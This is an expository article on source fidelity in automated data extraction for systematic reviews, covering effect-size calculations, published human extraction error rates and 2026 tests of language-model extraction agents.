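# Source fidelity in automated data extraction for research synthesis

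## Data extraction, extraction agents and the meaning of source fidelity

Data extraction is the copying of facts and figures from study reports into a table for a research review. People used to do all of it, but extraction agents now do much of the work. These agents are systems built on large language models that read the reports and fill in the table. Their entries are useful only if they have source fidelity, which means that the study report states or entails each value for the same group of people, outcome, time point and analysis.

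### Where extraction sits in a review

*Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health care. It explains that a systematic review aims to identify every study relevant to its question and to synthesise data on the studies' design, risk of bias and results. Reviewers search databases, screen titles and abstracts against eligibility criteria, obtain the full texts of those that remain, and extract data from them. Their unit of interest is the study, which may have several reports.

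Many reviews then include a meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. Reviewers first calculate the same summary statistic for each study to describe the treatment effect. They then take a weighted average of those statistics, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies.

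Extraction supplies the numbers for both stages. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) defines it broadly as moving data of any type from primary studies into standardised tables of any form. Some extraction is copying, and some requires calculation. Manual extraction is slow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) draws on a review of 536 COVID-19 modelling papers whose extraction by hand ran from February to December 2024. Li and colleagues warn that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely notice extraction errors.

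### From a form to a risk ratio

A workshop handout from Cochrane (2018) gives the example of a trial comparing granisetron, an anti-nausea drug, with placebo. In the trial, 3 of the 30 people on granisetron felt sick, compared with 10 of the 30 on placebo. A small extraction form for such a trial might look like this (the time point, the analysis, the answer on masking and the quoted sentence are invented).

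| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Nausea, yes or no |
| Time point | First 24 hours |
| Analysis | All randomised participants |
| Granisetron: participants with nausea / total | 3 / 30 |
| Placebo: participants with nausea / total | 10 / 30 |
| Does the report state that participants were masked to treatment? | Not reported |
| Supporting passage for the counts | "Nausea occurred in 3 of 30 patients on granisetron and 10 of 30 on placebo", p. 4 |

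Half of the form specifies exactly what the numbers represent. Li and colleagues list five elements that reviewers should collect for any outcome: its name, the instrument used to measure it, the metric for each participant (such as a final score or a change from baseline), the method of aggregation, and the timing. They also advise against questions that an extractor can leave blank, and recommend offering "not reported" and "cannot tell" as answers.

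The four counts fill a two-by-two table:

| | Nausea | No nausea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granisetron | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Placebo | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The risk of nausea is 3/30, or 0.10, with granisetron and 10/30, or 0.33, with placebo. The risk ratio is the first divided by the second:

$$RR = \frac{3/30}{10/30} = 0.30$$

A risk ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups (Higgins, Li and Deeks, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, 2024). Here granisetron cuts the risk by 70%.

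A meta-analysis works with the natural logarithm of this ratio and, in the commonest method, weights each study by one over the square of its standard error. For the granisetron trial the standard error of the log ratio is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{10}-\tfrac{1}{30}} \approx 0.61$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.98 and a weight of about 2.7. Now let an extractor type 4 in place of 3. The risk ratio becomes 0.40, the interval stretches from 0.14 to 1.14 and so takes in "no effect", and the weight rises to about 3.5. One wrong digit has moved the estimate and also given the wrong estimate more influence on the average.

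For outcomes measured on a scale, such as depression scores, reviewers often use the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It expresses results from studies that measured the same outcome with different scales in a common unit.

### How an extraction agent works

Before an agent can extract data from a PDF, software has to parse the pages into text that a language model can process, and this is where information first gets lost. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that parses only text, and acknowledges that the pipeline misses the content of tables and figures, where trial reports present many of their results. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an image of every page alongside the text, so that a model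 can look at tables as printed.

Designers then choose how much of the document the model receives. OpenExtract cuts each article into overlapping segments of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), ranks them by similarity to the question, and passes on the top three. The model therefore never receives an answer that appears only in a lower-ranked segment. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sends up to the first 400,000 characters of the paper at once, which avoids the retrieval problem but costs more as the number of papers grows. EviSearch gives one agent the whole document, requires another to search for its evidence, and compares their answers.

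The system receives a schema along with the text, as a machine version of the extraction form. In ReviewPilot, every item has a name, a data type and a description, and separate coding rules cover borderline cases. The EviSearch schema has 133 columns for prostate cancer trials. Each column's definition specifies the statistic, population, treatment arm, time point and unit, and includes instructions for when a publication reports the quantity under another name or omits it.

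The model replies in a structured format that software can read into a table. ReviewPilot instructs the model to give a value, verbatim excerpts and page numbers for each item, and to leave the value empty if the text neither states nor necessarily implies one. The software then checks that all fields are present and of the right type. These checks can detect a word where a number belongs but not a wrong number, as Xue and colleagues themselves point out.

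Some systems add a second pass. The agent in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes initial values and then re-reads the PDF to correct them. In EviSearch, a separate verifier reads the cited page and must work out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The order matters because a verifier that starts from the proposed number may just find it on the page and approve it.

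### Four questions to ask of every entry

Assessing source fidelity means answering four questions. The table applies them to one item from the granisetron form, the number of placebo participants with nausea in the first 24 hours. The correct entry is 10.

| Question | An entry that fails |
|---|---|
| Is the quoted passage in the source? | The agent enters 12 and quotes a sentence that the report does not contain. |
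| Does the passage support the value? | The agent enters 10 and quotes a genuine sentence, which says only that nausea was less common with granisetron. |
| Is the value bound to the right group, outcome, time point and analysis? | The agent quotes the genuine sentence with both counts and enters 3 for placebo. |
| Is it the value the review asked for? | The agent enters 14, correctly labelled as the placebo count at 48 hours, when the protocol calls for 24. |

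A computer can check whether a quotation appears in a document by searching for it, and many systems do. A match shows only that the text is there. Xue and colleagues mark a field "verified" when at least one of its excerpts is found in the PDF, and they note that this does not show that the excerpt supports the value, or that every value in a multi-value field is covered. A reader who sees "verified" in a finished table could easily think it means more than that.

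Support concerns the evidence given for a value, and an agent can attach a useless quotation to a correct number. The 10 in the table's second row is correct, but the quotation doesn't show that, so a checker has to go back to the report. A source can also support a value that it doesn't print, if the value follows from what it does print. If a report gives 33% of 30 participants, the count must be 10. If it gives 33% of 300, the count could be 98, 99 or 100, so none of them follows from the report.

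Binding is the link between a number and the details that define what it measures. The source sentence containing 3 and 10 is genuine and relevant, and it includes the 3 that the agent entered, but that 3 belongs to the other group. Because both groups now show 3 cases in 30, a drug that prevents nausea appears to have no effect.

The protocol, as well as the study report, determines whether an extracted value is the one the review wanted. Reports often give several results for one outcome, on different scales or at different times, and Li and colleagues recommend that protocols rank the acceptable ones in advance. Without such a ranking, two careful extractors can choose different results and both be right. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) gives an example from a comparison of two teams. One team extracted the intention-to-treat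 result, which counts participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, and the other extracted the per-protocol result, which covers those who followed the treatment as planned.

These questions don't fit an entry of "not reported" well, because it is a claim about the entire document and there is no passage to quote. Ahuja and colleagues accept such an entry from their agents only when it comes with a list of the pages read and what those pages contain.

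Source fidelity is separate from whether the study itself is true. In the Cochrane handout, a two-by-two table gives a grand total of 200, presumably by mistake, although the two groups add up to 60. An extractor who enters 200 has copied the source faithfully but recorded a false number. Because of this distinction, Li and colleagues prefer the form to record whether the article reported masking rather than whether masking took place. Fabricated data can also be extracted with perfect fidelity, so reviewers need other safeguards, such as searching for retractions and corrections. Fidelity also depends on which document is the source. Two reports of one trial may contradict each other, in which case the protocol has to specify which report takes precedence.

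### Measuring how often entries are right

To count errors, evaluators need a reference standard, a set of entries they treat as correct. Suppose there are 100 items, and the study reports give a value for 80 of them. An agent gets 66 of those 80 right, gets 4 wrong and leaves 10 empty. It correctly marks 19 of the other 20 as not reported and invents a value for one.

*Accuracy* is the share of all items that the agent handled correctly, including those it properly left blank, here 85 of 100. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of available values that it retrieved correctly, here 66 of 80, or 82.5%. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of the values it entered that are right, here 66 of 71, or 93%. Omissions lower sensitivity but not positive predictive value, so an agent that answers only the easy items can still have a very high positive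 predictive value.

*Concordance* is the share of items on which two sets of entries agree, whether or not those entries are correct. Gartlehner presented preliminary figures from 31 studies and 2,228 items, for which one team extracted data by hand and another checked the output of a language model. The two sets agreed on 76.5% of items. Adjudicators, who went back to the articles to settle the discrepancies, found errors in 11.8% of the human-led entries and 10.4% of the AI-assisted ones. Treating the human entries as correct would have put the AI-assisted error rate at 23.5%, more than double the rate the adjudicators found. Concordance can also lead to an underestimate of errors, because it counts a mistake made by both teams as agreement.

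Published scores with the same name are not always comparable. Achterberg and colleagues count a model's answer as correct if either of two researchers gave the same answer, and count an omission as a miss only if both researchers gave the missing answer. Both rules are lenient. Xue and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, count a field that is empty in both prediction and reference as a true positive for three of their five items. EviSearch calculates accuracy by averaging scores for correctness and completeness, with half marks allowed, whereas *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* defines it as the proportion of extractions with no errors.

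The choice of unit makes an even larger difference. The error rate per item is the share of items that are wrong, while the rate per study or per review is the share of studies or reviews with at least one wrong item. Suppose a review has 15 studies with 20 items each, and an extractor has a 2% chance of getting each item wrong, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one error is then $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, for each study and $1 - 0.98^{300}$, or 99.8%, for the whole review.

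In practice, errors tend to cluster because some reports are much harder to read than others. For a given number of errors, clustering lowers the proportion of studies affected but doesn't change the error rate per item. Six errors among those 300 items give an item error rate of 2%, but they affect 1 of the 15 studies (7%) if they all fall in one badly written report and 6 of the 15 (40%) if they fall in six different reports.

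Even specialists confuse error rates per study with error rates per meta-analysis. In slides, Gartlehner cites Mathes and colleagues for the claim that up to 63% of studies in systematic reviews have at least one extraction error. But the 63% there refers to meta-analyses. One team rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and, in 63% of the meta-analyses, found extraction errors for at least one of the two trials. The share of trials with errors could be anywhere between 31% and 63%, depending on how often both trials in a meta-analysis had errors.

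## How often human extractors err and when it changes results

Mathes and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2016 for studies of the mistakes people make when extracting data. They found only four that had counted errors, plus two that compared ways of checking or levels of experience. They concluded that errors are common, at rates of up to 50%, but have only a moderate effect on the results of reviews. However, the four studies each defined an error differently, and several figures that Mathes and colleagues reported differ from those in the studies.

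### Four early studies

Jones and colleagues (2005) had a statistician recheck the data in reviews by one Cochrane group. According to Mathes and colleagues, half of 42 reviews contained errors, but *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, 2009) gives the count as 20 of 34, or 59%. Twenty is 48% of 42, so the two accounts may differ only in their denominator. About 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as entering a standard error as a standard deviation. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so in groups of 25 it is a fifth of the standard deviation, and this mistake makes the standardised mean difference five times too large. Jones and colleagues reported that every data-handling error changed a summary result but none changed a review's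 conclusions. Tendal and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues published no figures on the size of the errors, so readers can't judge how many were important.

The 63% that Gartlehner misquoted comes from Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007). They examined 27 meta-analyses that used standardised mean differences and randomly selected two trials from each. They set the threshold for a discrepancy at 0.1, because many common treatments improve on placebo by only 0.1 to 0.5. Mathes and colleagues report that all 17 meta-analyses counted in the 63% crossed that threshold. Tendal and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, put the number at 10, or 37%, so the 63% probably includes smaller errors. When Gøtzsche's team recalculated those 10 meta-analyses with all their trials, seven pooled results were wrong. In two, a statistically significant difference appeared or vanished,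 and one meta-analysis was retracted.

Tendal and colleagues had ten researchers extract the same data from 45 trials in 10 Cochrane reviews. They worked for a week in separate rooms, with the trial reports and review protocols but without the finished reviews. Two researchers were counted as agreeing if their standardised mean differences and confidence intervals were less than 0.1 apart. By that test, pairs agreed on 53% of trial results and 31% of pooled results. The median gap between two researchers' pooled results was 0.22, nearly half the effect of inhaled steroids on asthma symptoms (0.49). A tenth of the pairs were at least 1 apart, though Mathes and colleagues report this as a tenth of the meta-analyses.

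Most of the disagreement came from the researchers' choices rather than careless errors. They chose different groups to compare in 15 trials, different time points in 9 and different scales in 6, whereas misreading or typing errors played a part in 4 and a reversed direction of effect in 4. None of the ten protocols ranked the measurement scales, and only three specified a time point. One trial reported no standard deviations. Five researchers left it out, and the other five each got a different result, ranging from −1.82 to 0.34 (one of them had also picked a different time point).

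Of the 100 pooled results that the ten researchers produced, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published one. Four of these, all for a review of supportive therapy for schizophrenia, favoured the control group where the published review had favoured the treatment. These figures describe researchers working alone, with no chance to discuss and settle their differences as review teams normally do.

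Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, distinguished errors from choices. They had written one of three reviews that compared total hip replacement with replacement of half the joint and shared many trials. For dislocation, death within a year and revision surgery, they compared the counts in the other two reviews with their own, usually 24 numbers from six trials per outcome. Between 8% and 17% of the numbers were errors, meaning they matched nothing in the trial reports. For example, one trial report gave only a total of seven deaths, but a review entered three in one group and four in the other.

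Another 8% to 42% of the numbers differed because reviewers selected different data. In one trial, three patients were still waiting for revision surgery, and two reviews counted them while the third did not. Mathes and colleagues combine the two categories into a single error rate of 8% to 42%, although Carroll and colleagues say that these choices are not errors as such.

Most of the pooled results barely changed. The three risk ratios for death within a year were 0.85, 0.87 and 0.80. Revision surgery was an exception when the analysis used one trial's 13-year results. Carroll and colleagues' own data showed a clear benefit, with a risk ratio of 0.33 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64), while another review's data gave a borderline result of 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01).

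### Errors in reviews of adverse events

These early samples were small. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked a far larger sample of 201 reviews from 2015 to 2020, all devoted to the harms of drugs, surgery and other treatments. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses of at least five randomised trials each. For every trial, the researchers compared the event and participant numbers in the meta-analysis with the trial's publications, supplementary files and ClinicalTrials.gov record, and with drug companies' websites. They counted a discrepancy as an error unless the reviewers had said they obtained data from the trial's authors.

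| Unit | Number checked | Number with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10,386 | 1,762 | 17.0% |
| Meta-analyses | 829 | 554 | 66.8% |
| Reviews | 201 | 171 | 85.1% |

If errors were independent, about 90% of meta-analyses of average size (12 or 13 trials) would contain at least one. The actual share is lower, partly because many meta-analyses are smaller and probably also because errors cluster. Of the 201 reviews, 167 stated that two people had extracted the data.

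Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types.

| Type | What happened | Trials | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The number is wrong, through a typing mistake, a miscalculation or the use of another outcome's data. | 867 | 49.2% |
| Ambiguous | Nobody can reproduce the number from any source, because the review defines the outcome vaguely and doesn't explain how its authors obtained the data. | 526 | 29.9% |
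| Zero assumption | The trial's sources don't mention the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero events. | 221 | 12.5% |
| Misidentification | The reviewers left out an eligible trial, included an ineligible one or counted one trial twice. | 115 | 6.5% |
| Mismatching | The numbers are correct but belong to the other group. | 33 | 1.9% |

The 17% therefore covers more than miscopied numbers. An ambiguous entry may be correct, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misidentification is not strictly an extraction error. Numerical and mismatching errors, where the source contradicts the entry, affect 900 trials, or 8.7% of the total. This narrower count is a better measure of how accurately people copy numbers. But entries in the "ambiguous" and "zero assumption" categories also lack source fidelity, because no source states or entails them, so the broader count is more relevant to whether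 readers can trust a table.

### When an error changes the result

Harms tend to be rare, which makes their estimates sensitive to small mistakes. Xu and colleagues imagine a trial of 100 people, half of them in each group, with two deaths on the treatment and one in the control group:

$$RR = \frac{2/50}{1/50} = 2$$

If an extractor enters one death on the treatment instead of two, the risk ratio becomes

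$$RR = \frac{1/50}{1/50} = 1$$

and a doubled risk of death turns into no difference. If 20 people had died on the treatment and 10 in the control group, the same slip of one death would have lowered the ratio only from 2 to 1.9.

A trial with three deaths provides very little evidence by itself, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 21 with the correct count and from 0.06 to 16 with the wrong one, so it gets little weight in a meta-analysis alongside larger trials. If a meta-analysis pools ten such trials, each with two deaths against one, and the extractor misses one death in one of them, the pooled risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.90. If each trial has 20 deaths against 10, the same error lowers it from 2 to 1.99. The error changes the pooled ratio about ten times as much when deaths are rare, but in both cases it changes the pooled ratio much less than the ratio in the affected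 trial. Pooling reduces the effect of an error much less in meta-analyses of two or three small trials.

Errors that bias results in the same direction don't cancel out. Xu and colleagues expect zero-assumption errors to pull the result towards no effect when the groups are of similar size, and mismatching errors to pull it in the direction opposite to the true effect. They can't predict the direction of bias for the other three types of error.

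To measure the errors' actual effect, they corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses and reran each with its original method. The estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (12.8%), including 13 (4.5%) where it changed by at least 50%. The direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%) and its statistical significance in 19 (6.6%), with 10 results becoming significant and 9 losing significance. In one meta-analysis, an odds ratio of 3.82, which had seemed strong evidence of harm, dropped to 0.93. Changes of 20% or more were more common in meta-analyses with several types of error (28.2%) than in those with one (10.4%).

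All 288 meta-analyses contained errors, so the share of all meta-analyses that would change is lower. But Xu and colleagues left out 266 others with ambiguous errors because nobody could tell what the correct numbers were. If those had changed at the same rate as the 288, about 4% of all the meta-analyses in the sample, or one in 23, would gain or lose statistical significance. That assumption may well be too optimistic, since a review that defines its outcomes vaguely may have other faults.

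Most extraction errors don't change a meta-analysis's main conclusion, but a few overturn it, both for counts of events and for continuous outcomes, such as scores on a scale. Carroll and colleagues studied counts of events, and most of their results held. Gøtzsche and colleagues sampled only continuous outcomes, and at least 2 of 27 meta-analyses (7%) gained or lost significance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier, more reassuring findings came from continuous outcomes and might not hold for rare harms, but the evidence doesn't show such a clear contrast.

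### Recent replications

Newer studies repeat more of the review process, which makes the sources of differences easier to identify. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) screened the full texts, extracted the data and redid the calculations for ten reviews, at first without seeing the original results. They found 27 discrepancies in the data from the 40 study reports that both they and the original reviewers had used. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, seven came from reading numbers off graphs, and seven arose because the review didn't make clear which of several results to extract. Only three were errors by the original reviewers, and one remained unexplained.

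After Hamilton and colleagues had corrected their own mistakes, five of the ten meta-analyses still differed from the originals by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval. None of the ten changed direction or significance, but the sample is too small to rule out a serious problem, since the confidence interval for the proportion that would change extends to 28%. Two did change direction or significance when the team handled difficult data differently, for example by leaving out unreliable estimates read from survival curves. The sample also favoured well-reported reviews, because only those gave enough detail to repeat the analysis.

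Hamilton and colleagues also describe a much worse result from an older study by Ford and colleagues (2010), who rechecked 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found 80 extraction errors. Statistical significance reversed in four of the 16. But the meta-analyses had also omitted 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones, so extraction errors only partly explain the reversals.

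Extraction errors also occur outside medicine. Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, re-extracted 5,703 results from 246 studies that had supplied data to 41 meta-analyses on sexual signals, such as birdsong and colourful plumage. The meta-analyses had missed an average of 16% of the relevant results in the studies they included. Many of the values originally entered were similar in size to the re-extracted ones but had the opposite sign.

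Five of the 41 meta-analyses (12.2%) changed between a positive effect, a negative effect and no clear effect when Pollo and colleagues added the re-extracted data, the missing results and some overlooked studies. They call this mostly good news, since the changes tended to be small. But they had rechecked only about a fifth of the underlying studies, and the unchecked data dilute any change. Of the 15 meta-analyses they could run on rechecked studies alone, 3 (20%) changed.

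### Why published error rates differ so much

Much of the variation in reported error rates comes from the unit studies count, such as data points or papers. In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) examined 96,675 data points from eight of their own company's reviews, using its records of checkers' corrections. The extractor's value was wrong in 2.26% of the data points, and in another 8.23% the checker found relevant data that the extractor had missed. When counted by paper, 59% had at least one error. The table shows these rates beside the others.

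| Study | What counts as an error | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Wrong value | Data point | 2.26% |
| Rice and colleagues | Relevant data missed | Data point | 8.23% |
| Carroll and colleagues | Number that matches nothing in the trial reports | Number | 8–17% |
| Xu and colleagues | Any of the five types | Trial | 17.0% |
| Jones and colleagues | Any error | Review | 59% |
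| Rice and colleagues | Any error | Paper | 59% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Error in at least one of two trials | Meta-analysis | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues | Any of the five types in at least one trial | Meta-analysis | 66.8% |

Comparing an extraction agent's accuracy per item with that of people requires a human rate per item, and the first two rows come closest to giving one. Almost any agent would look good against a benchmark of 63%. The figures from Rice and colleagues describe one company's work before checking and miss any error the checker overlooked, so they are rough and probably too low. They also show that people omit data more than three times as often as they enter a wrong value.

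Other specialists besides Gartlehner have mixed up these units. Rice and colleagues write that other studies found errors in 66.8% to 99.3% of papers, but the 66.8% matches the share of meta-analyses with errors in Xu and colleagues' study, where the error rate per trial was 17.0%. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* (2026) describes the four reversals that Ford and colleagues found as four of eight meta-analyses, but there were eight reviews, which contained 16 meta-analyses.

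How strictly a study defines an error affects its reported error rate almost as much. In Carroll and colleagues' study, 17% of the numbers in one review for one outcome were errors and another 42% were different selections, so counting every departure from the reference standard as an error would put the study's highest rate above 50%. Under a stricter definition, Hamilton and colleagues could have reported 27 errors instead of three. Allowing a tolerance lowers the rate. In Gøtzsche and colleagues' study, a threshold of 0.1 apparently cut the share of faulty meta-analyses from 63% to 37%.

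Some outcomes are harder to extract than others. Extracting a count of dislocated hips takes little interpretation, whereas calculating a standardised mean difference requires a mean and a standard deviation for each group, the right scale and the right sign. Harms fall in between because they are usually counts, but trials define the events differently. Xu and colleagues found errors in 19.9% of trials in reviews of drugs and 8.9% in reviews of other treatments, mostly surgery and devices. They suggest that bleeding during an operation, for example, is easier to define than liver toxicity.

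Unclear reporting adds errors that more careful copying wouldn't prevent. *Accelerating evidence synthesis for safety assessment through ClinicalTrials.gov platform* (2024) reports extraction errors in 1,497 of 7,605 trials, 457 of which couldn't be corrected because the reviews hadn't defined their outcomes clearly. The paper appears to draw on the same pool of reviews as Xu and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Unclear trial reports can also cause errors. Most of the errors that Carroll and colleagues found involved a single hip trial, described in two papers that gave its outcomes only as percentages. Only one paper gave the number of patients in each group, and one review team missed that paper and entered group sizes of its own.

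## How accurate extraction agents are before a human checks them

Rice and colleagues found that human extractors got about 90% of data points right before anyone checked their work. In tests published in 2026, leading models scored between about 75% and 96% on medical papers, depending on the papers and on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. This is roughly the same range as people, but models do far worse on harder material.

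### Results published in 2026

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models on 18 physiology papers, some from the 1980s, about how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that triggers heart muscle to contract. For each of 39 sets of experimental conditions, a model had to report two binding constants and five details of the experiment, such as the temperature and the form of the protein, for a total of 273 items. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the items right, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 90.6%, and the four Chinese models averaged 86.4%.

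The scoring was lenient. The models returned many rows that weren't in the reference standard, and Romanov and colleagues counted these separately instead of marking them wrong. GPT-5.5 produced 2.7 extra rows for every one wanted. The extra rows held real data that didn't answer the question, so a reviewer would still have to pick out the right row. The researchers also corrected the reference standard in places where almost all the models disagreed with it. This fixed real mistakes, including a wrong conversion factor, but it can't reveal mistakes that the models share with the reference.

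An expert wrote the instructions for this test. When GPT-5.5 drafted its own instructions, its score fell from 95.6% to 90.3% on a subset of eight papers. Agents that had to find the papers as well as read them did much worse, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 39.9%.

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, tested three models on 125 studies from completed medical reviews. They had developed EviStreams, a platform for AI-assisted extraction, and published the results in September 2026 as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

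$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent with a precision of 93% and a recall of 82.5%, for example, has an F1 of 0.87.

| Subject of the reviews | Studies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for jaw surgery | 10 | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.896 |
| Ibuprofen for children's pain after surgery | 43 | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Treating gum disease in people with diabetes | 29 | 0.846 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
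| Tests for oral cancer | 43 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

Scores vary more by subject than by model. The three models' scores differ by less than 0.05 within a row, but the gap between the easiest and hardest subjects is about 0.09 to 0.16.

Kosuri and colleagues then examined 1,003 disagreements between the models and the reference standard, concentrating on the items with the lowest scores. They blamed the models for only 30%. In 27% of cases the reference itself was wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported", even though two people had extracted every study independently. In another 24%, the human reviewers had calculated a standard deviation, converted a dose or read a number off a graph, while the models extracted only what the paper printed. They don't blame the models for these cases because the system doesn't allow them to infer undocumented conventions, but a meta-analysis that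 needs the standard deviation would still be missing it.

The F1 scores therefore understate how faithful the models were to the papers. But they may overstate how well the system would do on a new review, because the developers refined its instructions on papers from the same reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged about a third of the answers, including its own.

Other 2026 tests used slightly older models. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. Both models were fully correct on 315 items (82%). The researchers also report that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1%, but the categories in their results table add up to only 339 items, or 88.3%. The table also shows that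 GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 85.4% of items and Gemini 3 Pro on 84.9%. The marking was strict, since a correct mean without its range counted as only partly correct. Outright errors made up 6.5% of GPT-5.2's answers and 5.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Mishra, Vats and Wang, 2026), a conference abstract from November, already repeats the doubtful 95% figure in a summary of seven recent studies. It also cites an accuracy of 91% for AI-assisted extraction, which includes a human check, and accuracies of only 37.0% to 66.7% on some regulatory and clinical trial tasks.

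*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, published in August 2026, reports the largest of these tests. GPT-5.0 averaged 81.7% and GPT-4.1 averaged 78.0% on 536 modelling papers, with partial credit for incomplete answers. Each model processed the whole set for less than $10.

The lowest scores come from farming research. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, had six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extract data from 90 papers on growing two crops together. A human-made dataset supplied the reference, with 42 items for each experimental comparison. The researchers measured three things: how closely the values agreed with the reference ($S$), what share of the filled-in items had a counterpart in the reference ($F$), and what share of the reference items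 the model had filled in ($C$). They combined them as

$$E = \frac{2SFC}{SF + C}$$

The best approach, a single direct prompt, had a mean score of 0.577 in September 2026. An agent would get about that score if it filled in 60% of the wanted items, 75% of its entries had a counterpart in the reference, and those entries agreed with the reference 75% of the time. Splitting the work into stages or among several agents gave lower scores. Part of the shortfall was technical, because with the direct prompt the models returned no output for 4 to 42 of the 90 papers, depending on the model, and the researchers counted these as empty. When the researchers repeated a published analysis with the extracted data, most combinations of model and approach got the direction of the relationship right but not its size.

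A meta-analysis needs complete results, which are harder to get right than single items. A yes-or-no outcome needs four counts, as in the granisetron trial. An agent that gets each count right 96% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 85% of the time. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how well a workflow delivered complete results and reported an F1 of 86.3% when it started from the right documents. When the workflow ran end to end on seven cases, its F1 was 77.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best rival system.

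### Earlier models

An early proof of concept found higher accuracy. In 2023, Gartlehner and colleagues had the web version of Claude 2 extract 160 items from 10 open-access trials. It made 6 errors, an accuracy of 96.3%, according to the summary in *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026). With so few items, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, even if the errors were independent.

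The ten trials also seem to have been easy. Researchers developing an open-source system around GPT-4o later ran it on the same trials and got 84.4% of the items right when they requested all of them at once. The same method got only 61.6% right on five trials of therapy for insomnia. With OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, accuracy on the insomnia trials rose to 75.3% (74.2% for numbers and 81.7% for text). So a review team can infer little from 96% accuracy on one set of trials about how the same model would do on another.

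Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed the literature up to January 2025 and found 19 studies that compared generative AI with people on review tasks. Five of these covered data extraction, with Claude 2, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the share of incorrect extractions ranged from 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%. Clark and colleagues considered most of the 19 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias. Many used a single review or a convenience sample. In many, the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the evaluation to get better results, which probably makes the models look better than they would in a new review.

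In April 2025, researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses. Precision was generally high, but recall for statistical results ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, depending on the model and the prompt. Prompts written for the particular medical subject raised recall by an average of 14.8% and lowered precision by 0.8%. Having each model review its own answers raised recall by 1.8%.

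### Elicit

*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of Elicit, a commercial research tool built on language models, from August and September 2024. The test compared Elicit's answers on seven items for each of 20 trials with summaries from a nursing database, where one person extracts the data and another checks them. Elicit's answer matched the human one in 20.7% of cases and added correct information in 29.3%. It was partly right but left out something important in 45.7%, and was different or wrong in 4.3%.

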